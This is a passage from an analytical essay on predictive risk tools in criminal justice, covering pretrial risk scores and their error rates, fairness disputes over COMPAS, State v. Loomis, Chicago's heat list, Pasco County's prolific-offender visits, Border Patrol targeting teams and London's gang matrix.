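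The figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that detention prevents the offence completely. For that to happen, each person would have to stay in jail for the whole period the prediction covers, typically six months to two years. Moore and colleagues add that detention makes people more likely to commit crimes later, which would cancel part of the benefit.

Simpler rules do even worse. Some legislators want courts to presume that everyone facing certain charges is dangerous unless the defence shows otherwise. When Moore and colleagues applied such rules to the released defendants in New Mexico, they found that at most 5% of the people covered by each rule had been charged with a new violent felony. Detaining everyone charged with a violent felony was little more accurate than detaining people at random, and would have jailed at least 20 people for each violent felony prevented. The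 governor's spokesperson replied that the study mentioned nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies, which meant nearly 100 victims and their families. The spokesperson was right to point out the harm from false negatives, but that doesn't show that the proposed rules would have been a good way to prevent those crimes.

### What the data leave out

Pollanen acknowledges relying on one public dataset and using re-arrest to measure violence. Re-arrest is an imperfect measure because police arrest some innocent people and fail to catch some violent ones. If many violent offences never lead to an arrest, the true base rate is higher than the recorded one, and more of the flags are correct than appear so.

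The strongest objection is that the true base rate is higher than the recorded one because judges kept the most dangerous defendants in jail. Pollanen first replies that a judge needs to know what would happen if this defendant went free, and only released defendants provide evidence of that. That is true, but their outcomes are evidence only about similar defendants. Pollanen also says that a higher true base rate would make the analysis "more conservative", but it would lower the required ratio and make the tools look better.

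The second reply is more convincing. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang compared defendants who happened to get lenient judges with those who got strict ones and found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about 0.5 percentage points. Even if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, a tool would need a ratio of about 16 for half its flags to be correct, far above the 2 to 6 that current tools achieve.

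Finally, Pollanen presents supporters of the tools with a dilemma. If the detained defendants really were much more dangerous, judges had already identified them without help. If they were not, violence is as rare as it looks and most of the flags are wrong. Pollanen overlooks the possibility that the tools help identify risks that judges miss. In Utah, Imai and colleagues studied defendants whom judges had released without seeing the PSA. Within two years, 9.8% of those the PSA would also have released had a new arrest or citation, compared with 17.4% of those it would not have released. The PSA therefore provided information about risk that the judges had missed, at least for offending in general. It could still predict serious violence as poorly as Pollanen fears.

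### Unequal false positives

In its 2016 investigation "Machine Bias", ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, counting scores of 5 or more as high risk and any new arrest as reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.9%) had high scores, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). Among those arrested again, low scores were more common for white defendants (47.7%) than for Black defendants (28.0%). COMPAS's makers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of re-arrest.

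Both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that unequal error rates result from using an equally predictive score on groups with different base rates of re-arrest. In Broward County, those rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A longer 2017 version proves that if a tool's flags are correct equally often in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups.

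In the following example, two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates, but in both groups the flag is correct 60% of the time and misses 40% of offenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend | 500 | 200 |
| Offenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of offenders missed | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

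A harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in Group B. This is because, under the formula for the odds, equally reliable flags require a higher likelihood ratio in the group with the lower base rate. The likelihood ratio is the share of offenders flagged divided by the false positive rate, so at least one of these must differ between the groups unless the tool makes no mistakes.

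Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines organisers who keep people over six feet tall off a caving trip for their own safety, judging height by stride length. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Yet among people who would have fitted, the organisers exclude 40 of 80 men and only 20 of 100 women, because more men are tall. To equalise the two rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Equalising false positive rates in court would likewise mean jailing some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same chance of re-arrest.

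In Long's second example, the state gives high scorers money instead of jailing them. Equalizing false positive rates would then require Black defendants to have higher scores than white defendants to get the money. Long argues that a fair procedure instead sets a threshold that gives proper weight to everyone's interests, and uses scores that mean the same for each group.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reach a similar conclusion in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which recommends treating people with similar risks alike. They also show that calibrated scores can be unfair. A bank that assessed loan applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, could turn away reliable borrowers from poor districts even if its scores were perfectly calibrated. Leaving out personal traits can also be unfair. Women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar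 records, so a tool that ignores sex overstates their risk.

Long, Corbett-Davies and Goel make a good case against equalising the rates, but the gap may still be harmful. A Black defendant in Broward County who stayed out of trouble was nearly twice as likely to have a high score as a white defendant who did the same, and a judge could have jailed him because of that score, whatever the statistical reason for the gap. That is a reason to raise the threshold for everyone or to attach milder consequences to a high score. Either change would reduce the burden on harmless people in both groups.

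Their case also depends on what the score measures. Police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use, so two defendants with the same chance of arrest may not be equally likely to commit a crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* suggests predicting arrests for violence instead, which are probably less distorted. Mayson recommends the same, adding that the people most likely to face any new arrest are not those most likely to face one for violence. Violence is the right harm to predict, but it is rarer, so by Pollanen's bound a tool that predicts it will usually be wrong about the people it flags. A tool that predicts any arrest will be right more often, but the arrests it predicts partly reflect police habits and rarely justify jail.

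### How much risk justifies detention

Even if everyone faces the same threshold, courts must still decide how high to set it. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the detention of dangerous defendants but described it as a "carefully limited exception" to liberty. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. In an older survey of federal judges that Pollanen cites, the average respondent took "clear and convincing" to mean about 75%. This standard concerns how sure a judge must be of a finding, not how likely the crime must be, since a judge can be very sure that a defendant has a one in ten chance of hurting someone.

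Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk assessment on everyone who visits its motor vehicle office, and briefly jails those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object, but 16% was the six-month re-arrest rate among defendants whom one Florida tool classed as high risk. Mayson can find no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat defendants differently from other people who are equally dangerous. She concludes that the same threshold should apply to both, and calls this the parity principle.

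An arrest is evidence of danger, but that evidence belongs in the estimate of risk, and the parity principle compares people whose estimates are already equal. Detaining defendants may also cost slightly less than detaining other members of the public, but the difference would seldom matter. In one of Mayson's calculations, detention was worth its cost if each member of the public had a 34.4% chance of committing an aggravated assault, or each defendant a 33.6% chance. Jail before trial also does a harm of its own, because some defendants plead guilty only to get out.

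The parity principle still allows detention, because Mayson thinks a high enough risk could justify detaining anyone, accused or not. She proposes allowing it only when a person has a substantial likelihood of committing a serious violent crime within six months and nothing milder would reduce the risk enough. She leaves open whether "substantial" means 5%, 30% or 60%. Legislators should choose a number, or judges should have to state the one they are using.

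Stevenson and Mayson designed their survey to help set that number. Megan Stevenson describes the method in the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. In the online questionnaire, people first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two, for example a month in jail or a burglary. If they chose jail, the next question offered a longer stay. At the end, they said how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The questions covered burglary, robbery and serious assault. The jail time was always the respondent's own, because Stevenson expected people to care less about a stranger they assumed had done something wrong.

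Nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, according to *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article in The Appeal by the same two researchers. Another third had experienced crime or had a loved one who had.

The median respondent in the survey described earlier thought a month in jail was as bad as a serious assault. About 2.5% of people in the highest COMPAS risk group are re-arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one violent offence, and by the survey's measure it would do forty times as much harm as it prevented. Detaining a defendant for two weeks could prevent as much harm as it causes if the defendant had a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time. Stevenson and Mayson know of no tool that can identify such people.

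The harm of detention would exceed the benefit even if the forty-to-one figure were much too high. If police caught only half of violent offenders, the true rate would be 5% and the harm would still be twenty times the benefit. If a detainee's suffering counted for a tenth as much as a victim's, on the assumption that most defendants are guilty and will get credit for the time, the original ratio would fall to four to one.

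But the survey left out rape and murder, which respondents would surely have considered worse than a month in jail, and perhaps worse than many years. A strong enough threat of either crime against a particular person could therefore justify detention. That decision would have to be based on evidence of the specific threat, because murder is far too rare for a general risk score to predict.

### Judges with and without the scores

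Judges would still make predictions without the tools. Stevenson points out in George Mason University's *'Pre-crime' judgment a thing of the future?* that courts based decisions on predictions of future crime long before there was software to make them. In that sense, she says, "we already live in a 'Minority Report' state". The software makes the predictions explicit, so others can check them. Pollanen's bound also applies to judges who don't use the software, but nobody publishes likelihood ratios for them.

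The best-known evidence in favour of the tools comes from New York City. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that simple machine-learning models could predict which defendants would miss court dates better than judges could. In their simulation, a court that followed such a model could detain fewer people and reduce racial disparities without more missed court dates. Missing a court date is more common than serious violence, so it is easier to predict. The simulation also assumed that the court would follow the model's recommendations.

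Judges often don't follow risk scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analysed preliminary data from the first randomised trial of the PSA, in Wisconsin. Giving the judge the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared a judge's false positives and false negatives with and without the PSA and found no significant improvement in either.

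The Utah trial found a larger effect. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 cases in which judges were randomly given the PSA or not. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges ordered it in about 28% of cases if they had seen the PSA and about 20% if they had not. Judges who saw the recommendation still demanded cash bail in most of these cases.

Pollanen suggests that judges may disregard the tools because they sense that a flag gives them little information. That could explain why a judge releases someone with a violence flag, but in Utah the judges were mostly rejecting advice to be lenient. Stevenson's explanation in the University of Virginia School of Law podcast fits better. Like the hospital doctors, judges get bad publicity only for releasing the wrong person, and they may lose their jobs over it. A more accurate score would not remove the incentive to detain people.

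A risk score also does not measure what bail or detention would achieve. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types. Two would behave the same whatever the judge did, one offending and the other not. Cash bail would stop the third type from offending and cause the fourth to offend. A score based on what people do when released groups the third type with those who would offend anyway, although bail would prevent offences only by the third. Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah therefore depended partly on values, and decisions made with it looked better the more harm an analyst attributed to cash bail.

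Risk scores have had some influence on sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of them for people convicted of felonies. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), they found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and relied on the scores less over time. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges also consider them less to blame, so a judge who followed the scores strictly would have given longer sentences because of a trait that many judges see as a reason for mercy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that removing bias from a score may not remove it from sentences, because judges decide how to use the score. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that such tools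 have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### State v. Loomis

Risk scores have a modest effect on average, but some judges cite them when sentencing a defendant. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. When the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, he cited a COMPAS report that classed Loomis as high risk. Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took account of his sex.

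The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records behind his risk score, that including sex made the score more accurate, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score. But it also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must carry written warnings about the secrecy of the formula, its reliance on group data and concerns about racial disparities. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

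The first restriction is hard to enforce, because a score can influence a judge who then gives other reasons for the sentence. Loomis also lacked the remedy that Justice White had relied on in *Barefoot*, cross-examination of the psychiatrist, because the formula behind his score was secret. The warnings call for caution but don't include how often the tool is wrong. Pollanen proposes a label showing how often violence flags are correct, which would be about one time in nine at current performance and a 3% base rate.

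## Police lists of likely offenders in Chicago and Pasco County

The police in Chicago and in Pasco County, Florida, scored people who were living at home, many of them facing no charge, and then sent officers to see them. No judge reviewed the scores first, and the people scored had no hearing at which to dispute them. Eric Loomis, by contrast, had already pleaded guilty to two offences when a judge read his risk score.

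### Who got a score in Chicago

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began trying to predict who would become a "party to violence", someone who shoots another person or gets shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model. The first five produced the Strategic Subject List, known in the city as the heat list, and the department called the sixth the Crime and Victimization Risk Model.

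*Predictions put into practice* (2016), an evaluation by RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, reports that version 1 used only each person's direct and indirect links to homicide victims through shared arrests. Suppose police once arrested Adam with Ben, and on another occasion arrested Ben with Carl, and somebody later killed Carl. Ben then has a direct link to a homicide victim and Adam has an indirect one. The model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave more weight to recent ones. It estimated each person's risk of being killed, not their risk of killing someone, but the department treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest".

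Later versions assessed the risk of shooting someone as well as the risk of being shot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the eight facts that version 5 used: the person's age at the latest arrest, the number of times he had been the victim of a shooting, the number of times he had been the victim of a serious assault, his arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, any gang affiliation, and whether his involvement in crime was rising. Younger people scored higher. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

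The software scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. A driver arrested for speeding could have a score, but someone who had survived a shooting and never been arrested could not. The department explained that arrested people have an identification number in its records and victims do not.

### What commanders did with 426 names

On 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the first list and left its 22 district commanders to decide what to do about them. It expected commanders to tailor their response to each person and to use existing anti-gang programmes where possible. In seven districts, commanders sent officers to find the people on the list. In ten, they told officers to make contact only if they came across someone on it, and the other five used both approaches.

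Saunders and colleagues also sat in on the meetings at which commanders answer to their superiors. More than two-thirds of the 48 presentations they watched did not mention the list. One suggestion from senior officers was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences, since they were released at once, and to look for ways to detain them for longer. Only one district, home to fewer than 5% of the people on the list, tried something closer to prevention. Its commander, or someone acting for her, visited listed people with a representative of a non-profit that arranges services for former offenders, and told them or their families that the listed person was at risk of being killed.

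### The RAND evaluation

The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the evaluators compared people on the list with people who had scored as high but were left off. This was possible because each district was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers plus anyone with the model's maximum score, and headquarters staff then changed some names by hand.

Saunders and colleagues began with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrests and earlier contact with the police, which left the equivalent of 273 people. The listed group still had somewhat higher scores and more indirect links. The analysis adjusted for both differences, but it could not adjust for what headquarters staff knew when they chose one name over another. If staff picked men whom detectives already suspected,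 the two groups differed from the start.

Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month after the list appeared. But the evaluators found falls at least as large when they moved the start date in their analysis to one of the six previous months, so the decline had begun before the list. The next table gives the results for individuals over one year. The last column shows the range that probably contains the true figure, calculated from the evaluation's standard errors.

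| Outcome | Likelihood compared with similar unlisted people | Probable range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 times | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 times | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 times | 0.64 to 3.9 |

Only the result for shooting arrests is statistically significant, and it is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group. The ranges for victims are so wide that the list could have cut shootings of listed people by more than half or raised them by three-quarters.

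The extra arrests could mean that the list provoked people into violence. The evaluators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because the records lacked a date for four of the nine shootings. Listed people had more contact with the police than the comparison group, but this did not account for the arrests. The department attributed them to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. This practice may have solved some cases, but it would also lead to more arrests of listed people even if they were no more likely than their unlisted neighbours to shoot someone, because detectives who start with a list will find fewer suspects who are not on it.

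John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the execution more than the idea. He said the programme "just got lost" among other police initiatives until officers needed to locate suspects (Fortune, 2016).

The list's accuracy was poor at first. Three of the 426 people on it died by homicide within the year, out of 405 homicide victims in the city. Twenty-nine people on the list, or 6.8%, were recorded as victims of a shooting or were arrested for one. The institute later reported that an improved version was right about 29% of its top 400 people over 18 months. That is a large improvement, if it held up in use, but about seven in ten would still have been false positives, and the 29% includes people who were only victims.

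### Robert McDaniel

The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) begins in mid-2013, when Robert McDaniel, then 22, opened his door on the West Side of Chicago to two uniformed officers, a neighbour who was working with the police, and a fourth man. Knight Science Journalism notes that McDaniel had several arrests but only one minor conviction. The police also knew that his best friend had been killed. The visitors told McDaniel that an algorithm had predicted he would be involved in a shooting, but could not predict whether he would be the shooter or the victim. According to NextDraft's *Flaw & Order*, social workers offered to help him find a job, while the police warned him that they would be watching.

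The police kept returning to McDaniel's house and to the shop where he worked, and people in the neighbourhood decided he must be an informer. A visit from documentary makers made them more suspicious. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* reports that a man McDaniel thought was a friend then called from outside the house and asked him to come and explain again how he had ended up on the list. McDaniel says these suspicions got him shot, and later shot again.

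If he is right, the visit caused the harm it was meant to prevent, and anyone checking the model against police records would count him as a correct prediction. But he might be wrong, because he lived in a violent neighbourhood, had already lost a friend to violence, and could have been shot without ever being on a list. The film-makers also did some of the damage. The RAND figures do not show whether he is right, because they are consistent with either a large rise or a large fall in shootings of listed people. Still, the danger he described was easy to foresee, since neighbours who see police cars outside a man's house will think he is talking to the police. A counsellor could have given him the same warning by telephone.

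Being correctly flagged did not protect Shaquon Thomas, a rapper with a score of more than 500, who was shot dead at 19 in what the police described as a gang feud. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* reports that he had already been wounded in a shooting at 18, so the danger to him was clear without a model.

### The Inspector General's findings

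By the time RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department was using version 5. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department could respond to the bad results by saying the model had changed, but it had no independent evidence that the new one worked better.

The Inspector General's office examined the last two versions and found that the department had left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, so they did not reflect whether someone had stayed out of trouble or started shooting people in that time. Some records had no age, though age strongly affected the score. Others showed people committing crimes after the date of their deaths, or having more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten.

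Officers also misunderstood what the score meant. About 16% of people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95% and an intelligence officer thought it was everybody. All sworn personnel could look up the scores, whatever their duties. From March 2015, officers mentioned them in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The department had also shared scores with the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors, although senior technical staff assured the Inspector General that no outside agency had access.

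The scores counted arrests that had not led to a conviction, so a man acquitted by a jury could still have a higher score because he had been arrested. The department told the office in August 2019 that it planned to abandon the programme, and did so on 1 November. Its federal grant had run out in September, and it had never obtained the institute's algorithm, which it would have needed to run the programme alone.

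### Points and visits in Pasco County

While Chicago's commanders had mostly neglected their list, Sheriff Chris Nocco built his department around one in Pasco, a largely white county of about 500,000 people. He took office in 2011 promising to stop crimes before they happened. *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation by Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi, describes how the system worked.

Every three months, software gave people points based on their criminal records. They got points for being suspects or for being arrested, even if prosecutors dropped the charge. They got more if they had missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in at least five police reports, even if only as a witness or victim. Analysts then reviewed the results by hand and chose about 100 "prolific offenders", whom the department's manual described as "not likely to reform". The manual did not state the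 criteria analysts used to choose other targets, including a "Top 5".

Between 2015 and 2020 the department targeted 946 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 checks, an average of about 13 per person. One target, Rio Wojtecki, was 15 and had been arrested once, almost a year earlier, for sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorised bicycles. He already had a probation officer. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about five months, although they admitted more than once that he was not getting into trouble.

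When families would not cooperate, deputies looked for breaches of local rules. Tickets for missing house numbers and a broken-down car cost Wojtecki's mother $100. Another teenager's mother was fined $2,500 for keeping five chickens. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said his team measured people's grass with a tape measure and his captain wanted targets to feel uncomfortable enough to move away. Rodgers had a grievance, since he was a plaintiff in a lawsuit that accused the department of pushing out employees who criticised its policies, including this programme, but documents that came out later support his account. One deputy wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison", according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff.

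Deputies kept visiting people whose behaviour had improved. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies came to her home at 7:32 a.m. on New Year's Day 2018. They said they would keep checking on her for a "couple of years". Matthew Lott, who was put on the list at 14, had finished a residential programme, earned a school-leaving certificate and found a maintenance job. A deputy told his mother that the checks would continue because he was still labelled a prolific offender in the system. He died by suicide six weeks after a visit in October 2018. His mother does not know why, and the sheriff's office said it would be irresponsible to blame the policing programme.

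### Grades and abuse records

The department kept a separate list of 420 schoolchildren who it thought might "fall into a life of crime". The Tampa Bay Times reported later in 2020 that analysts combined school records, state child-welfare files and the department's own data, and graded pupils in 16 categories. A child counted as "at risk" in a category for getting a D, missing school three times in a quarter, seeing violence at home or suffering abuse. The department did not tell the children or their parents, and the schools superintendent said he had not known about this use of the data.

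A spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida sheriff keeps ‘secret list’ of potentially criminal students* said the list was for children at risk of many things, including truancy, self-harm and becoming victims. The manual mentioned only the risk of crime. The sheriff's office also cited a study in which young people with several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious offenders. Such a finding could be true and still be nearly useless for identifying individuals, because many children have a bad term or a violent parent but few of them become serious criminals. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose work the manual cited, said the method would pick out a large number of children, nearly all of whom would never get into serious trouble.

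An abused child is likely to need help whether or not he would ever commit a crime, so the forecast added little to the case for helping him. It did give police officers a reason to hold his file. The manual told officers stationed in schools to use their relationships with pupils to find "the seeds of criminal activity".

### The sheriff's defence and the lawsuit

Nocco's office said that objective data reduced bias, that other departments used similar methods and that the newspaper had picked extreme cases. It also pointed out that burglaries, larcenies and car thefts had fallen since 2011. Some evidence supports this defence. The *Times* found no sign that the programme singled out people by race, and two parents of targeted teenagers said they were glad that deputies had stepped in. The crime figures are weaker support, because property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest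 nearby police jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco.

In *Taylor v. Nocco*, four residents argued that the programme violated their constitutional rights. One of them, Robert Jones, said deputies had visited his home hundreds of times in a year and had arrested his son 16 times and Jones himself six times, once over long grass (FOX 13 News, *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). The sheriff fought the case for more than three years and settled in December 2024, just before the trial.

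In the settlement, the sheriff admitted that the checks violated the Fourth Amendment by going beyond the ordinary permission that anyone has to knock on a door. The sheriff also admitted that they interfered with the plaintiffs' family relationships, protected by the First Amendment, and with their liberty, protected by the Fourteenth. A federal court can enforce the sheriff's promise never to revive the programme. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. In a response quoted by Reason (2024), the department credited its approach with reducing crime and declined to apologise.

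All three admissions are about the visits, not the scoring. The agreement binds only one sheriff's office and sets no precedent, so another department could keep a similar list and argue that its officers make fewer visits.

### A card with twenty telephone numbers

Both departments described their lists partly as a way of reaching people who needed help. Christopher Mallette, who directed a violence-reduction group in Chicago, said that they wanted to show people "the carrot and the stick", according to the AI Incident Database. In Chicago, the police used scores to refer people to social services, and the county sheriff used them to find prisoners for voluntary classes in anger management and resolving conflicts. But during the 2013 pilot only one of 22 districts formally offered any help, and the RAND evaluators could not tell whether anybody on the list had received a service. The score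 could also help put a person into a programme of tougher prosecution, and people who had received a visit offering help could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again.

Pasco's help for its targets was a palm-sized card with the addresses and telephone numbers of 20 clinics, charities and public agencies. When the *Times* asked what resources the department had given Matthew Lott, the department mentioned the card. Half a dozen targets said they had not received one before the newspaper shared its findings with the department. Deputies then took printed guides to two of the families. As help for schoolchildren, the department cited fishing trips and gifts of clothes.

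The Pasco sheriff's office had a 30-person section and a $2.8 million budget for intelligence-led policing. A former lieutenant said that superiors asked at the end of each shift how many checks his squad had made, and a former captain said that deputies who made too few could lose their assignments. Nobody seems to have asked how many people had found a job or a counsellor. Chicago and Pasco both gave their lists to police officers, who can always make another visit but have few jobs or hospital places to offer, so people on the lists mostly got visits.

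Wojtecki could not refuse the 21 visits the way people can turn down an offer of help, and neither could his mother and sisters, who had not been flagged.

### How visits raise scores

A prediction that someone will offend can be self-fulfilling even if nobody's behaviour changes, because closer policing adds entries to that person's record. Suppose two men each commit ten trivial offences a year, such as driving without a seat belt. The police notice one in twenty of the first man's offences but one in four of the second man's, because they visit him every week. Over two years, the first man gets one entry on his record and the second gets five. If entries earn points towards a place on the list, the second man stays on it, the visits continue, and his growing record seems to confirm that he belonged there.

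Pasco's rules made this especially likely. On each check, deputies recorded what they learned about the target and the target's friends and relatives. Arrests, suspicions and repeated appearances in police reports raised a person's score. A fine for overgrown grass came with a court date, and missing it raised the score again. Because deputies were looking for reasons to arrest the people on the list, the department could not use later arrests to show that it had listed the right people.

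Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the effect for places in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white areas, so the algorithm would have sent patrols there. When Lum and Isaac simulated patrols recording extra crimes in the places they visited, the algorithm rated those places as riskier still. The result depends on patrols finding more crime wherever they go, which is plausible for drugs but less so for murder.

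The Chicago data clearly show only the first half of the loop. Listed people were 39% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one recorded contact with the police. They were also arrested somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

A department can weaken the feedback loop by scoring people on events that come to light without police looking for them. A gunshot victim usually goes to a hospital even if no officer was watching, but a drug arrest requires an officer to search someone. Chicago's Version 6 moved in this direction by dropping drug arrests and gang affiliation, although it kept arrests for carrying weapons, which also depend on whom the police search.

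### The case for a list

Even so, the idea behind Chicago's first model was sound. About 18,000 people were on the list or were linked to a homicide victim through arrests. They made up less than 1% of the city's population, but about one in six of the people killed over the following year. Their yearly risk of being killed was around 0.4%, compared with 0.03% for other Chicagoans with an arrest record. A city that wants to prevent killings has good reason to start with them, and failing to identify someone at risk may lead to a death.

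Police can also use focused deterrence, which has evidence behind it. Police, prosecutors and community members speak directly to small groups already involved in violence. They warn that another shooting will bring heavy enforcement against the group, and offer help to anyone who wants to leave. A review by Anthony Braga and David Weisburd (2012), which Saunders and colleagues cite, found promising reductions in crime.

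That evidence does not easily apply to a computer-made list. In the programmes that Braga and Weisburd reviewed, police and community groups chose participants from people they knew to be involved in violence. Most of the studies measured crime across a community and did not follow the people who received warnings, so a programme could have reduced crime overall while harming some of them.

The method also depends on a bargain in which the police leave people alone if the shooting stops. Pasco offered Taylor and Lott no such bargain, and deputies kept visiting them after they stopped getting arrested. Greene's objection to prepunishment applies here, since a burden imposed on a person whatever he does gives him no reason to behave. Kennedy, who researched focused deterrence, called Pasco's treatment of teenagers "child abuse".

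The best list would therefore be short, recent and based more on shootings than on arrests, and it would go first to people who can offer help to those on it. Nobody has tested such a list in Chicago or Pasco.

### Border Patrol and the Montana traffic stop

Los Angeles dropped its own scoring of individuals in 2018, and by 2020 many experts considered such programmes discredited. But in September 2026, *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) revealed that the US Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyse data about drivers, including their finances, and pass names or vehicles to local police. Cox identified one team in Washington State and another in Texas.

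The story came out through the case of Kyle Olson, who works on a licensed cannabis farm in California. He was driving home to Wisconsin in May with cannabis products in his car when James Beck, a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, stopped him and said that his number plate was partly hidden. Officers charged him with driving under the influence, and later with possessing drugs with intent to distribute. According to a Border Patrol agent's account in his case file, the stop came about after the agent saw "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", as quoted in Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026). Beck wrote that the agent had told him of a vehicle with signs of possible drug trafficking, according to Uncovered Investigates' *The Highway Tip Sheet* (2026).

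Despite their name, on this evidence the teams look for crimes in progress rather than forecast future ones. The agent's tip was that a particular car might be carrying drugs that night, and Beck could check at the roadside. This is ordinary detection with unusual data, so it falls outside pre-crime as Dick imagined it. Like pre-crime, though, it risks false positives, because very few drivers are trafficking drugs and a pattern of payments that fits a trafficker may also fit a waiter, a market trader or an employee of a legal cannabis farm.

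The flag in Olson's case was at least partly right, since there were drugs in the car. It should be far easier to check whether such flags are usually right than to check the accuracy of a forecast, because each search either finds something or does not. Border Patrol could count the stops its teams prompted and work out what share turned up evidence of a crime. Its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, told reporters the work complies with the law and privacy rules, but would not discuss methods, data or targeting criteria. The privacy group EPIC complains in *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency has also refused to explain how it got the financial records. Techdirt assumes the agency collects them in bulk, but the known documents do not establish this.

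Critics call this parallel construction, meaning that the police find a second, public reason for a stop and conceal the first. *Whren v. United States* (1996) makes this easy by allowing officers to stop a driver for a genuine traffic violation whatever their real motive. Olson learned the real reason only because prosecutors charged him and had to hand over documents. If the police stop a driver on the same kind of tip, search him and release him without charge, he gets no such documents and will probably go on believing that they stopped him over his number plate.

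## London's gang database and what a flag does to work and housing

The Gangs Violence Matrix, which London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used from 2012 until February 2024, named people officers believed were in street gangs and graded each by risk. The Met routinely gave the list to councils, landlords and other public bodies, while the police in Chicago and Pasco County mostly kept theirs for their own officers.

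### Getting on to the matrix

Each of London's 32 boroughs kept its own list, and the Metropolitan Police combined them. To add someone, the force required reliable intelligence of gang membership from more than one source, which could be the police, a partner agency or the community. It did not require a conviction. A gang meant a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who saw themselves as a group and took part in a range of crime and violence.

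Officers then scored the people they had listed. Arditti and Bryant (2018), a Met employee and a professor of policing, explain in *The Matrix Reloaded* that the score combined past arrests, convictions and intelligence about violence or weapons. Suspected homicide was among the most heavily weighted items. Victims of violence also received a score. The total put each person in a red, amber or green band. The score covered only the previous twelve months, so someone could drop from red to green overnight when an old incident passed out of that period.

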